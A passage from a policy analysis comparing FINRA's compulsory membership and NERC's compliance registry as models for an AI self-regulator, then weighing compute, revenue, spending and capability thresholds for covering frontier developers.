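After SECO closed, the SEC still had to check that NASD was supervising these firms. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported in 1986 that the number of registered broker-dealers had risen by 64% in the early 1980s while the SEC had fewer staff to oversee self-regulators. The SEC also seldom used the sanctions Congress had given it against self-regulators, preferring to negotiate. A supervising agency saves money by handing over direct regulation, but if it also cuts its oversight staff, it may not notice when the self-regulator does poor work.

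Politicians still sometimes ask whether the SEC should take over FINRA's work. PIABA's *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC* describes a congressional hearing at which Sherman, a Democratic member, raised the question and said he was agnostic about the answer. FINRA oversees about 620,000 brokers, so the SEC would take on far more than it gave up in 1983.

### How the membership rule works

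In 1964 Congress used section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act to give the SEC power over firms outside NASD. In 1983 it replaced that paragraph with the membership requirement. The requirement is a single sentence, and each part of it affects who has to join.

A broker or dealer that has to register with the SEC may not carry out a trade in a security, or try to persuade anyone to buy or sell one, unless it belongs to a registered securities association. The ban does not cover certain short-term instruments, such as commercial paper, or "exempted" securities, which include US government bonds. A firm can also stay out of an association if it trades only on an exchange it belongs to, since the exchange is then its self-regulator.

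The sentence does not mention NASD or FINRA, so in theory a firm could satisfy it by joining a different association. In practice, general securities firms must join FINRA because no other association is open to them, though a rival could still register if it met the conditions.

A firm that trades without being a member breaks federal law, and the SEC can take it to court, so FINRA does not need authority over outsiders to keep them out of the market. The licensing process also stops most firms from trading without membership. Under section 15(b)(1), as published in the U.S. Code (2017), the SEC's approval of a new broker-dealer does not take effect until the firm has joined an association, or an exchange if it will trade only there.

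Section 15(b)(9) lets the SEC exempt any broker-dealer, or a whole class of them, from the membership requirement, with or without conditions, if it considers this consistent with the public interest and the protection of investors. Congress did not limit the size of exempt firms, set an expiry date for exemptions or require the SEC to review them.

Expulsion now has much harsher consequences than it did when SECO existed. An expelled firm can no longer trade lawfully unless it does all its business on an exchange that admits it or the SEC exempts it. Other self-regulators can refuse to admit the firm because it was expelled. Its owners cannot simply open a new firm either. Unless the SEC approved, the Maloney Act already barred a dealer from membership if one of its partners, officers or controlling owners had been expelled or had caused an expulsion.

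The harsher penalty has made the timing of appeals more important. Under the Maloney Act, an appeal to the SEC automatically suspended the association's penalty. FINRA's rules let an expulsion take effect during an appeal unless the SEC steps in, and by the time a firm wins it may have no customers left. In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine, a brokerage firm, before the SEC could review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, but the court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot put a firm out of business without prior government review. Anyone who makes membership compulsory should therefore expect to provide that review before an expulsion takes effect, and should give the supervising agency enough staff to do it quickly.

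### An exemption that became a gap

A trader on the floor of a stock exchange might occasionally need to trade elsewhere, for instance to offset a risk it had taken on. Strictly applied, the rule would have made that trader join NASD for a few transactions. The SEC used its exemption power to adopt Rule 15b9-1, which avoided this.

Mayer Brown's *SEC Significantly Narrows Exemption from FINRA Membership for Proprietary Trading Firms* (2023) sets out the old conditions for exemption. A firm had to belong to an exchange, have no customer accounts, and earn no more than $1,000 a year from trading outside the exchanges it belonged to. Income from trading on the firm's own account did not count towards that limit if the firm traded with or through another registered broker-dealer. A firm without customers could do all its trading this way, so it could trade billions of dollars of shares and still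 have no income that counted towards the limit.

This hardly mattered while the firms using the exemption were floor traders. After computers took over much of the trading, a high-speed trading firm could trade entirely with its own money across many exchanges and private trading venues at once, and meet the exemption's conditions as easily as a floor trader did.

In April 2023, 64 registered broker-dealers belonged to an exchange but not to FINRA. Some traded hundreds of billions of dollars of securities a month. Floor traders of earlier decades had typically belonged to a single exchange, but only 22 of these firms did, and 18 belonged to more than ten.

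These firms answered to the SEC and to their exchanges. But an exchange mainly polices trading in its own market, and FINRA, the self-regulator with primary responsibility for trading away from the exchanges, could not examine or discipline a firm that was not a member. A firm's trading on private venues could therefore go without oversight from any self-regulator, even if the firm belonged to a dozen exchanges.

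The SEC proposed narrowing the exemption in 2015, proposed it again with changes in 2022, and adopted the new rule in August 2023. It abolished the $1,000 allowance along with the exclusion that had made the limit meaningless. Firms had a year from the rule's official publication to comply, which gave them until September 2024. The amended rule left an exchange member without customers these choices:

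| How the firm trades | What it must join |
|---|---|
| Only on exchanges it already belongs to | Nothing more |
| On another exchange, when its own exchange's designated broker sends the order there to comply with rules protecting the best quoted price | Nothing more |
| On another exchange, by sending the order through a broker of its choice | That exchange, or FINRA |
| Off its exchanges, through another registered broker-dealer, solely to complete the share portion of a combined order for shares and options | Nothing more, but it must have written procedures to show that the trades qualify |
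| Off the exchanges for any other purpose | FINRA |

A firm can thus avoid FINRA by joining more exchanges, but only if it gives up almost all its other trading. Two of the exceptions in the table are still exemptions, but the SEC limited each to a particular kind of trade, whereas the old exclusion covered nearly anything a firm did with its own money.

FINRA made joining easier, much as NASD had done in 1983. It planned to decide these firms' applications within 60 days, instead of the usual maximum of 180. A trading fee could have been very expensive for firms that buy and sell all day, so FINRA also exempted their trades on their own exchanges.

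Even the amended rule applies only to firms that must register with the SEC as brokers or dealers, and some large trading firms took the view that they did not. In February 2024 the SEC adopted a broader definition of a dealer that would have required more of them to register. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that November, ruling that the SEC had exceeded its authority, and the SEC dropped its appeal in early 2025. The additional firms that the broader definition would have covered could therefore remain unregistered and trade off the exchanges without joining FINRA.

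### Writing a membership rule for AI developers

Congress needed only one sentence to make broker-dealers join NASD because they had been required to register with the federal government since the 1930s. AI developers need no comparable permission to train or release a model. A law would first have to create one, for example by requiring developers to register before releasing a frontier model in the United States. It could then let registration take effect only once the developer had joined the self-regulator. The second stage of Hassabis's plan would require frontier models to pass tests before release. This could serve as the permission, but Hassabis attaches it to the model, not to the firm's membership.

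It may be worth starting the register before the self-regulator exists. The SEC knew the names of 6,766 firms before NASD opened, and in 1964 it could write to every dealer that had stayed out. A register of AI developers would show who was missing from a voluntary body, and it would be a small burden on those developers. It would also expose disputes over the definition early. This is useful because, when membership depends on a licence, a firm that escapes the licence also escapes the self-regulator, as the fight over the word "dealer" shows. Congress would do better to settle the definition in the statute, or clearly authorise the agency to change it, than to leave the agency to stretch old wording.

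The drafter also has to decide whether a developer may choose direct regulation by the government. Thomas's July plan partly resembles SECO, since companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the supervising agency instead of the self-regulator. But dealers chose SECO, whereas Thomas assigns companies to the agency by what they do, which gives them less room to choose the easier regulator. There would still be the cost of a second set of rules and examiners, and a developer that publishes some of its models and sells access to others might have to satisfy both regulators.

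Letting firms choose between the self-regulator and the government would be riskier in AI than it was in securities, because AI has so few firms. If even one leading developer chose the government, the agency would need a full team of specialists, which is the expense that self-regulation is supposed to avoid. But with no alternative, a developer such as Meta or Cohere could be regulated by a body that its biggest competitors had designed. Mutual-fund dealers made the same complaint in 1964, and Congress responded by giving them an alternative. A compromise would be to let the agency take over a developer's supervision only after finding that the self-regulator had treated the developer unfairly. This would give developers some protection without letting them leave merely because they disliked a rule.

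Some exemptions will be necessary, perhaps for university researchers or companies that make minor changes to someone else's model. Rule 15b9-1 shows how easily an exemption can be based on the wrong measure. The SEC limited a narrow category of income when the risk came from the volume of trading. Exempting AI developers with little revenue could be a similar mistake, because a well-funded laboratory might build a very capable model before it sold anything. Thomas's April plan avoids this by also counting computing and research spending.

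An expiry date on each exemption would help with mistakes that nobody foresees. The agency could publish each year how many developers used each exemption and what they had built, and the exemption would lapse after two years unless the agency renewed it. The SEC narrowed Rule 15b9-1 eight years after first proposing to do so, and the old exemption stayed in force throughout. An AI exemption could become badly outdated in that time, since eight years before December 2026 OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2.

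## Binding firms through a compulsory register: the US electric grid

Broker-dealers join FINRA because the SEC will not let most of them trade otherwise. Congress would have had trouble using that method on the electric grid. The utilities were already running, cities and federal agencies owned many of them, and no regulator was likely to cut off a city's power because its utility refused to join a private association. In 2005 Congress instead made reliability standards binding on every company that uses, owns or operates the high-voltage system, whether or not it belongs to the body that writes the standards. This meant that someone had to identify those companies.

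### From voluntary standards to a legal duty

The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast, and its standards were voluntary for decades. On 14 August 2003, overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and failed. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Investigators for the two governments found that FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines had failed, had broken several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine it.

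Two years later Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section requires all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system to "comply with reliability standards" that take effect under it (U.S. Code, 2014). The bulk power system consists of the high-voltage transmission network and the generation needed to keep it stable. It excludes the local lines that carry power to homes.

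Section 215 covers federal power agencies, municipal utilities and rural electric cooperatives, which are exempt from most economic regulation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), according to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024). Many of them had to deal with a new regulator after 2005. The section also covers companies that only use the grid. Two decades later, this let FERC order NERC to include data centres without a new law from Congress.

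The statute let anyone apply to become the "Electric Reliability Organization", but FERC could certify only one applicant. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. FERC must approve each standard before it binds anyone, and either body can then enforce it. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

NERC membership is still voluntary and free. Members elect the committee that chooses NERC's trustees. A utility that resigned would lose its say in that choice but would still have all its duties under the standards. Its customers would still pay the charges on electricity users that fund NERC. The utility could even keep voting on new standards, because NERC has a separate pool of voters for those. A threat to leave, which can keep a voluntary body's rules mild, would therefore put little pressure on NERC.

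### How a company gets onto the register

The phrase "users, owners and operators" is too vague for a company to know whether the standards apply to it, so NERC keeps a compliance registry of the companies that must obey them. FERC's regulation, eCFR's *§ 39.2 Jurisdiction and applicability*, also requires these companies to register and to follow the rules of NERC and its regional bodies. Six regional bodies handle most of the registrations for NERC.

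The registry lists each company by function. The owner of a power station is a generator owner, and the company that runs it is a generator operator. Other functions include owning transmission lines, balancing supply and demand within an area, and distributing power to customers. Each standard specifies which functions it applies to. A small power producer, listed under one or two functions, therefore has far fewer standards to follow than a large utility, which may be listed under many.

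Under the registry criteria's size thresholds, the register also covers a conventional generating unit of more than 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA; one MVA is roughly a megawatt), or a plant with more than 75 MVA in total, if it connects to the grid at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more. These thresholds are only presumptions. NERC can designate a smaller company by showing that the company matters to the system's reliability, and a larger company can avoid registration by showing that it does not.

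The regional body can register a company that appears to meet the criteria, even if the company objects. It normally begins by asking the company for information. Once registered, the company can appeal within NERC, where a committee of the board of trustees has traditionally decided such cases. After that it can appeal to FERC, ask FERC to reconsider, and finally go to a federal appeals court.

Penalties are also subject to government review. NERC must file each penalty with FERC, and the penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after filing, which gives FERC time to step in. An appeals court found that this kind of prior review was missing when FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities.

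When FERC approved the first standards in 2007, some companies feared fines for breaking rules they had not known applied to them. FERC accepted NERC's solution, which was to add any company it had overlooked to the registry and make it comply from then on, without penalising it for earlier violations. This is fair to a small company that misread the criteria, but it weakens the duty to register, since a company that keeps quiet risks little more than having to comply later.

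### Companies that fought registration

In 2007 Direct Energy Services and two other power marketers appealed to FERC against their registration as "load-serving entities". The marketers, which bought electricity wholesale and sold it to customers over other companies' wires, argued that they owned no physical equipment and that the registration criteria covered only companies directly connected to the bulk power system. NERC replied that without them on the register, nobody would be responsible for some of the duties connected with their customers' demand.

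FERC ruled for the marketers that December. It accepted that there might be a gap, but held that NERC could not fill it by applying its criteria to companies they did not describe, and told NERC to find another solution. NERC amended the criteria the next year so that the company that owned the local wires would take on the duties, and in 2015 it abolished the load-serving category.

Power producers with long private lines were less successful. New Harquahala owned a gas-fired plant in Arizona and the 500 kV line that joined it to the grid. The western regional body registered the company as a transmission owner and operator as well as a generator. The company objected that its line served only its own plant and that the transmission standards were meant for utilities that ran networks. In 2008 FERC upheld the registration because New Harquahala had to coordinate the line's protective equipment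 with the equipment at the other end to keep a fault from spreading.

Two wind farm companies, Cedar Creek in Colorado and Milford in Utah, made much the same argument in 2011 about lines dozens of miles long. FERC again upheld their registration but agreed that many of the transmission standards made little sense for a wind farm. It told NERC and the regional body to work out with the companies which requirements should apply. NERC later rewrote several standards to cover generators with such lines, and FERC approved the changes in 2013. After that, NERC seldom had to treat a power producer as a transmission company.

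NERC fined the Southwestern Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower, $19,500 for breaking cybersecurity standards, and FERC upheld the fine. The agency accepted that it had to follow the standards but disputed the fine, and in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington threw it out. Congress must use unmistakable language to allow monetary penalties against the federal government, and the court found none in section 215. Federal agencies therefore have to obey the standards, but NERC cannot fine them.

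The court case was about the statute, but the earlier appeals were mostly about which category a company belonged in. An AI register would attract similar appeals. A company that sells access to a model someone else trained could argue, as Direct Energy did, that the criteria describe another business. FERC responded well in that case by holding NERC to the published criteria and making it change them openly, which gave other companies warning and a chance to comment.

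### Moving the line for solar, wind and batteries

The original size limits suited a grid with large power stations, where the owner of a small one could be left out because losing it would hardly matter. That reasoning began to fail as solar farms, batteries and modern wind turbines spread. These feed the grid through inverters, which convert their output into the grid's alternating current. An inverter's settings determine whether it keeps running through a brief disturbance or cuts out. Many plants have similar settings, so they can all cut out at once.

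In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines, and solar plants producing about 1,200 megawatts cut out, although the plants were undamaged. Similar events followed in California and Texas. Many of the plants in these events were big enough to register, but many others on the grid were not. A solar farm consists of many small units, so only the 75 MVA registration threshold for a whole plant applied to it. A 50 MVA farm did not have to follow any NERC standard, even if a dozen others like it stood nearby.

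In November 2022 FERC ordered NERC to plan how it would register the owners and operators of inverter-based plants that were individually too small for the registry but together had a material effect on the grid. FERC approved the plan in May 2023, and NERC had three years from then to finish registering them. In its petition to FERC for the new criteria, NERC described early coordination with the Solar Energy Industries Association, the trade group for many of the companies it was about to bind.

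FERC approved the new registry criteria in June 2024. They added a second category of generator owners and operators, for those with inverter-based plants that contribute to a total capacity of at least 20 MVA and connect at 60 kV or more, according to *Closing a 16 Percent Gap in Grid Oversight* by MRO, the regional body for much of the Midwest. The change cut the minimum capacity by almost three-quarters and also lowered the minimum voltage.

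NERC's regional bodies then had to find the plants. Texas RE's *IBR Registration Update* (2025) describes two rounds of requests. The first gathered contact details, and the second asked owners for wiring diagrams, connection agreements and other documents. The number of plants kept changing as developers cancelled projects or connected new ones. The first round had also misidentified some plants. WECC's *FAQ IBR Registration Initiative Category 2 GO and GOP Registration Process* told owners in the West that they could not wait until the deadline to send their data, because there were so many plants to assess.

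By October 2025 the six regional bodies had identified 720 candidate plants with a combined capacity of 32,176 MVA. The West had the most, with 282. The average plant was about 45 MVA, which explains why the old limit had missed so many. One company may own several plants or pay another company to run them, so the number of companies added to the registry will differ from the number of plants.

Changing the registry did not by itself make the standards apply to these companies, because the standards relied on a separate glossary that defined generator owners and operators more narrowly. NERC asked FERC to approve matching definitions in August 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (2025). FERC had approved the new registry criteria 14 months earlier. The drafters of an AI register could avoid this problem by using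 the same definitions of covered companies in the register and the rules.

The first set of standards became enforceable against the new companies on 15 May 2026, three and a half years after FERC's order and nearly ten years after the California fire. These standards cover matters such as modelling, protection systems and voltage control, according to Graftaas, in *Upcoming Category 2 IBR Compliance Requirements*. The new limits look sensible, but NERC was slow to apply them to equipment that was spreading quickly.

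### Data centres

Data centres can disturb the grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. When the voltage dips, their protective equipment may switch them to backup power, leaving the grid with more electricity than it needs. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared this way in Northern Virginia. The owners of these sites were not on NERC's registry, which covered the companies that supplied and carried electricity but not its large consumers.

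On 1 April 2026, NERC proposed a new type of registered company, the "computational load entity". It would cover sites using at least 20 megawatts (MW), with a 60 kV connection and more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC (2026) also prepared an alert on how to model, connect and operate such loads. NERC thought the advice would help data-centre companies too, but could not require them to follow it because they were "currently not registered".

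FERC turned NERC's plan into an order on 16 July. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC supported the work but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". It gave NERC until 31 December to file the first standards and said it expected the registry criteria by the same date. NERC must also file a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already set itself the December deadline, but the order made it harder for NERC to delay.

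Six days later a fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia cut demand on the grid run by PJM, the operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres had tripped offline in the largest such event in PJM's history. PJM regained control in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC allows. It found no significant effect on reliability but recorded large swings in voltage and frequency. A bigger loss of demand might be harder to contain, and data centres are growing quickly.

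NERC revised its proposal on 19 August. NERC (2026) said it was responding to comments on the first draft, and it replaced the single new type with two, the computational load owner and the computational load operator. *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises companies on NERC's rules, describes the other changes. The minimum size rose to 50 MW and the minimum voltage to 100 kV, and a new definition of a "site" would help determine which facilities counted. A 30 MW data centre that the April draft would have covered would now be exempt.

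NERC had lowered the limits for solar farms, but it raised them for data centres after companies complained or commented. That may have been reasonable, since NERC can compile a short list of the biggest sites faster than a long one. But if many data centres of 30 or 40 MW respond to the same dip in voltage, NERC will have repeated the mistake it made with solar farms.

| Type of facility | Size limit | Voltage limit | Position in early December 2026 |
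|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional generator | More than 20 MVA for a unit, or 75 MVA for a plant | 100 kV | In force |
| Smaller solar, wind and battery plants | 20 MVA in total | 60 kV | First standards enforceable since 15 May 2026 |
| Data centres, April draft | 20 MW, with more than 1 MW of computing equipment | 60 kV | Replaced in August |
| Data centres, August draft | 50 MW | 100 kV | Not yet in force |

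Companies could comment on the registry criteria, which NERC's board adopts and FERC must approve, but not vote on them. They could vote on the standards if they had joined the voter pool by 3 September. In August, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, wrote to company heads asking them to ensure that the standards passed on the first ballot. NERC can register a company against its will, but it normally needs industry votes to pass the standards the company must follow.

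The standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They still applied to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC sent its proposal to FERC, and PJM submitted a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). In slides from August, Texas RE anticipated FERC's approval in 2027.

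NERC does not yet register data centres as such, but it probably will soon. AI developers that own or run large sites would then be on a compulsory federal register. Their duties would cover the sites' effects on the grid, but not the models trained there.

### Registration compared with membership

A self-regulator with a register never has to expel anyone. FINRA can expel a firm because thousands of others can take over its customers, but NERC could not shut down the only utility in a city. When a utility breaks a standard, NERC fines it and orders it to fix the problem, and the utility stays bound by the standards. An AI self-regulator might be just as reluctant to shut out a leading developer if hospitals and government offices relied on that developer's models.

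Google's plan for a frontier AI regulatory organization is close to this design because its "membership" would be automatic. But the plan has no rule for firms that refuse to take part. Under Section 215, those firms have the same duties as everyone else and pay fines if they neglect them.

Registering companies by function would suit AI too. One company may train a model, a second run it on its servers and a third sell a product based on it. A membership rule would have to specify which of them must join, and might then give all of them duties that only the first could carry out. A register could list all three and give each the duties that fit its work. The risk is that a company can end up in a category written for a different kind of company, as the disputes over private power lines show. FERC and NERC eventually solved that problem by rewriting the standards.

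A register is also easier to extend, provided that Congress writes the underlying duty broadly. Section 215 already bound every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system, so FERC brought in small solar farms without a new statute by having NERC change its criteria. The SEC did not have that freedom when it tried to redefine "dealer". An AI statute would be as easy to extend if it bound "developers of frontier models" and let the supervising agency set the measurable test, although the statute would need to guide the agency's choice.

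The biggest weakness of a register is that someone has to find the companies. A broker-dealer must get the SEC's permission before it trades, whereas NERC's regional bodies had to track down hundreds of solar farms that were already running. Their search was easier because every plant is wired to a utility that knows where it is. An AI developer, however, can train a model in rented data centres that also serve thousands of other customers. The cloud provider may be the only outsider that knows how much computing the developer has used, so an AI register would probably need a rule requiring cloud providers to report their largest customers.

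Registration can also come too late. NERC began registering small solar farms and proposed registering data centres only after both had disturbed the grid. An electricity system can usually recover from such an event, as PJM did in July, and NERC can then write a standard to prevent the next one. The harm from a dangerous AI model may be permanent. Copying NERC's practice of forgiving what firms did before they registered would therefore be particularly risky, because a developer could release its model first and register afterwards.

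Fines may deter AI developers less than they deter utilities. A utility cannot move its power lines abroad, and its regulators know what it owns. A foreign AI lab might ignore a fine, and a rich domestic one could treat it as a cost of releasing its model early. Losing the American market would matter more to both, so Congress could ban unregistered developers from releasing frontier models in the United States. Developers would still not have to join anything, but they would have a reason to come forward before release.

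## Setting the line that decides which AI developers are covered

NERC can set its threshold in megavolt-amperes because a power plant's capacity is a fair guide to how much it can disrupt the grid. AI has no equally good measure. Most existing laws base the threshold on the computation used to train a model, often together with the developer's revenue. Google, OpenAI and others would rather base it on tests of what a model can do.

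Where to set the line depends on its purpose, and people who argue about the numbers often have different purposes in mind. The line could be meant to cover the leading developers in a given year, or every developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. For now these are mostly the same companies. But training gets cheaper every year, so smaller developers will eventually build models as capable as those that worry people today, and by then the leaders will have more capable ones. A line meant to cover only the leaders would have to rise as their models improve, but it would then miss smaller developers whose models are dangerous, and covering them requires keeping the line at the same level of capability.

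### The numbers in laws and proposals

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its line at 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started training, a model with more than that amount. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" and its affiliates also had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework.

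New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for such models, but the governor negotiated amendments that replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

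The European Union set its line ten times lower, at 10²⁵ training operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that line poses "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. This brings extra duties, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

Anthropic (2026) proposed the same figure for the United States in its Advanced AI Framework, but would cover only developers that also have more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), keeps 10²⁶ and adds a minimum of $100 million spent on training in the past year. Google would use 10²⁶ only until the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the self-regulator wrote a capability standard.

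Some proposals set no numerical threshold. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "specified capability thresholds" without defining them, and Hassabis leaves the choice of benchmarks to the standards body.

| Law or proposal | Training computation | Size of developer | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | No test | No test |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million gross revenue | No test |
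| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million revenue for the main duties | No test |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ (presumption) | No test | Can also bring in a model below the line |
| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research | Possible later |
| ARI | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100 million a year on training | Planned |
| Google | 10²⁶ at first | No test | Replaces computation |
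| OpenAI | None | No test | Thresholds not specified |
| Hassabis | None | No test | Scores on a changing set of benchmarks |

### Counting computation

When the California Department of Technology advises on new definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold based on computation does well on all three criteria.

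A developer can estimate the total in advance. For most language models, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word fragment) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶.

An outsider can estimate the same total from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that has long been standard for training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for nearly four months. If each chip-hour costs $2, the run costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many startups can afford.

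The company that owns the chips knows how many hours a developer has used but may not know what the developer used them for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, owner, code and data, and that an outside auditor check the log. The log is meant to show whether companies are slowing their research, but it would also help show how much computation went into a given model. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That error is small compared with the tenfold difference between the competing lines. A more serious problem is that a company could rent computation elsewhere and leave it out of the log.

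The rules also have to specify which computation to count. SB 53's definition includes reinforcement learning but does not mention computation used by a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one, which the preamble to the EU AI Act does include. Numerical precision also matters, because newer chips gain much of their speed by using shorter numbers, and a simple count treats an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. A developer that switches to the shorter format can therefore do more operations for the same money and reach the line sooner, without necessarily building a better model.

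Careful drafting can mostly solve these problems. A harder one is that computation has become a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Many had used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), and an Anthropic colleague confirmed that the totals included reinforcement learning.

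Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the line is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it, while several versions of Opus did not. But SB 53 attaches some duties to each frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report at release, and those duties would not apply to a model below the line even if it were among the best in the world. A self-regulator could avoid this by using the line to decide which firms must belong and applying its rules to all of a member's highly capable models.

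Kaplan's disclosure also weakens a common objection to a lower line. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a cutoff of 10²⁵ was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His estimate puts the leading models at about 10²⁷. Some may well be at that level, but most of the Claude models from 2026 were less than ten times above Anthropic's proposed line.

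### How quickly a computation line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, a model of equal capability will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after t years:

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
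|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |

Lowering the line from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ therefore gains only about 15 months. The line would have to fall by about 14% every month to stay at the same capability.

The sixfold figure is an estimate of the general trend, and a new method may take a while to spread from the lab that invented it. Nesov thinks the methods that became available to Anthropic in 2026 were worth about a threefold gain. Even if the gain were only threefold a year, after about 25 months a developer could reproduce a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations, and Congress might take that long to amend a statute.

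Some of this drift is harmless if a self-regulator only aims to cover the leaders, since a company that reproduces an old model is not at the frontier. But a leader can also use better methods, and so fall below the line while still in the lead. The drift matters more if the self-regulator is concerned with catastrophic misuse, because each year the line leaves out more of the developers that can build a model with a given dangerous skill.

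### Revenue and research spending

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply. Auditors already check it, and a developer usually has a good idea of its sales before the year ends. Revenue therefore works well for setting fees or deciding which developers can afford yearly examinations.

Revenue is a poor test of how dangerous a developer is. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 with no product for sale. Under SB 53's revenue test, such a company would not count as a large frontier developer, however big a model it trained. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a startup whose sales took off in February would not be subject to the heavier duties until the following January.

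The type of revenue counted matters nearly as much as the threshold. SB 53 uses gross revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained one large model would qualify on its grocery sales. Anthropic would count only revenue from AI, which is fairer to the supermarket but harder to audit. A search company that uses AI to choose advertisements could attribute nearly all of its income to AI or very little, and would have a reason to report less to avoid being covered.

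A threshold based on research spending would cover a well-funded startup that a revenue threshold would miss. Research spending also tends to rise before a model is released, so an agency could act earlier. Public companies report their total research spending but don't have to separate AI from the rest, and private companies publish neither figure. An agency would need the power to demand these figures, and it would need a rule for what they include. Anthropic's $1 billion minimum applies to all AI research and development, while ARI counts only training. A company with thousands of researchers and a modest computing budget might meet Anthropic's test and fail ARI's.

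A spending threshold, like a computation threshold, weakens over time because efficiency gains make a dangerous model cheaper to build. A fixed $1 billion minimum would eventually cover only very large companies, even if a laboratory with $50 million could by then build the kind of model that worried people when Congress passed the law.

### Measured capability

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a safety body cares about. Google's proposed standard would assess whether a model could meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hassabis's benchmarks would identify the models nearest the frontier. Google's standard might cover a specialised biology model that scores too low on general benchmarks to be covered by Hassabis's. If a self-regulator's job is to prevent catastrophes, Google's approach fits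 better.

However, a developer cannot be sure before training whether its model will cross the line, so a line based on test results fails the first of California's practical criteria. Testing at release would also miss the period when only the developer's own staff use the model. ARI says there is already evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous levels before the public gets access, and it would apply the rules to them from that point.

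Pretraining loss gives developers one early indication of how capable a model will be. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower loss means better prediction. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure and proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on it, according to Kaplan. Kaplan published Anthropic's record in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for limits. A coverage rule based on loss would miss the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking skill.

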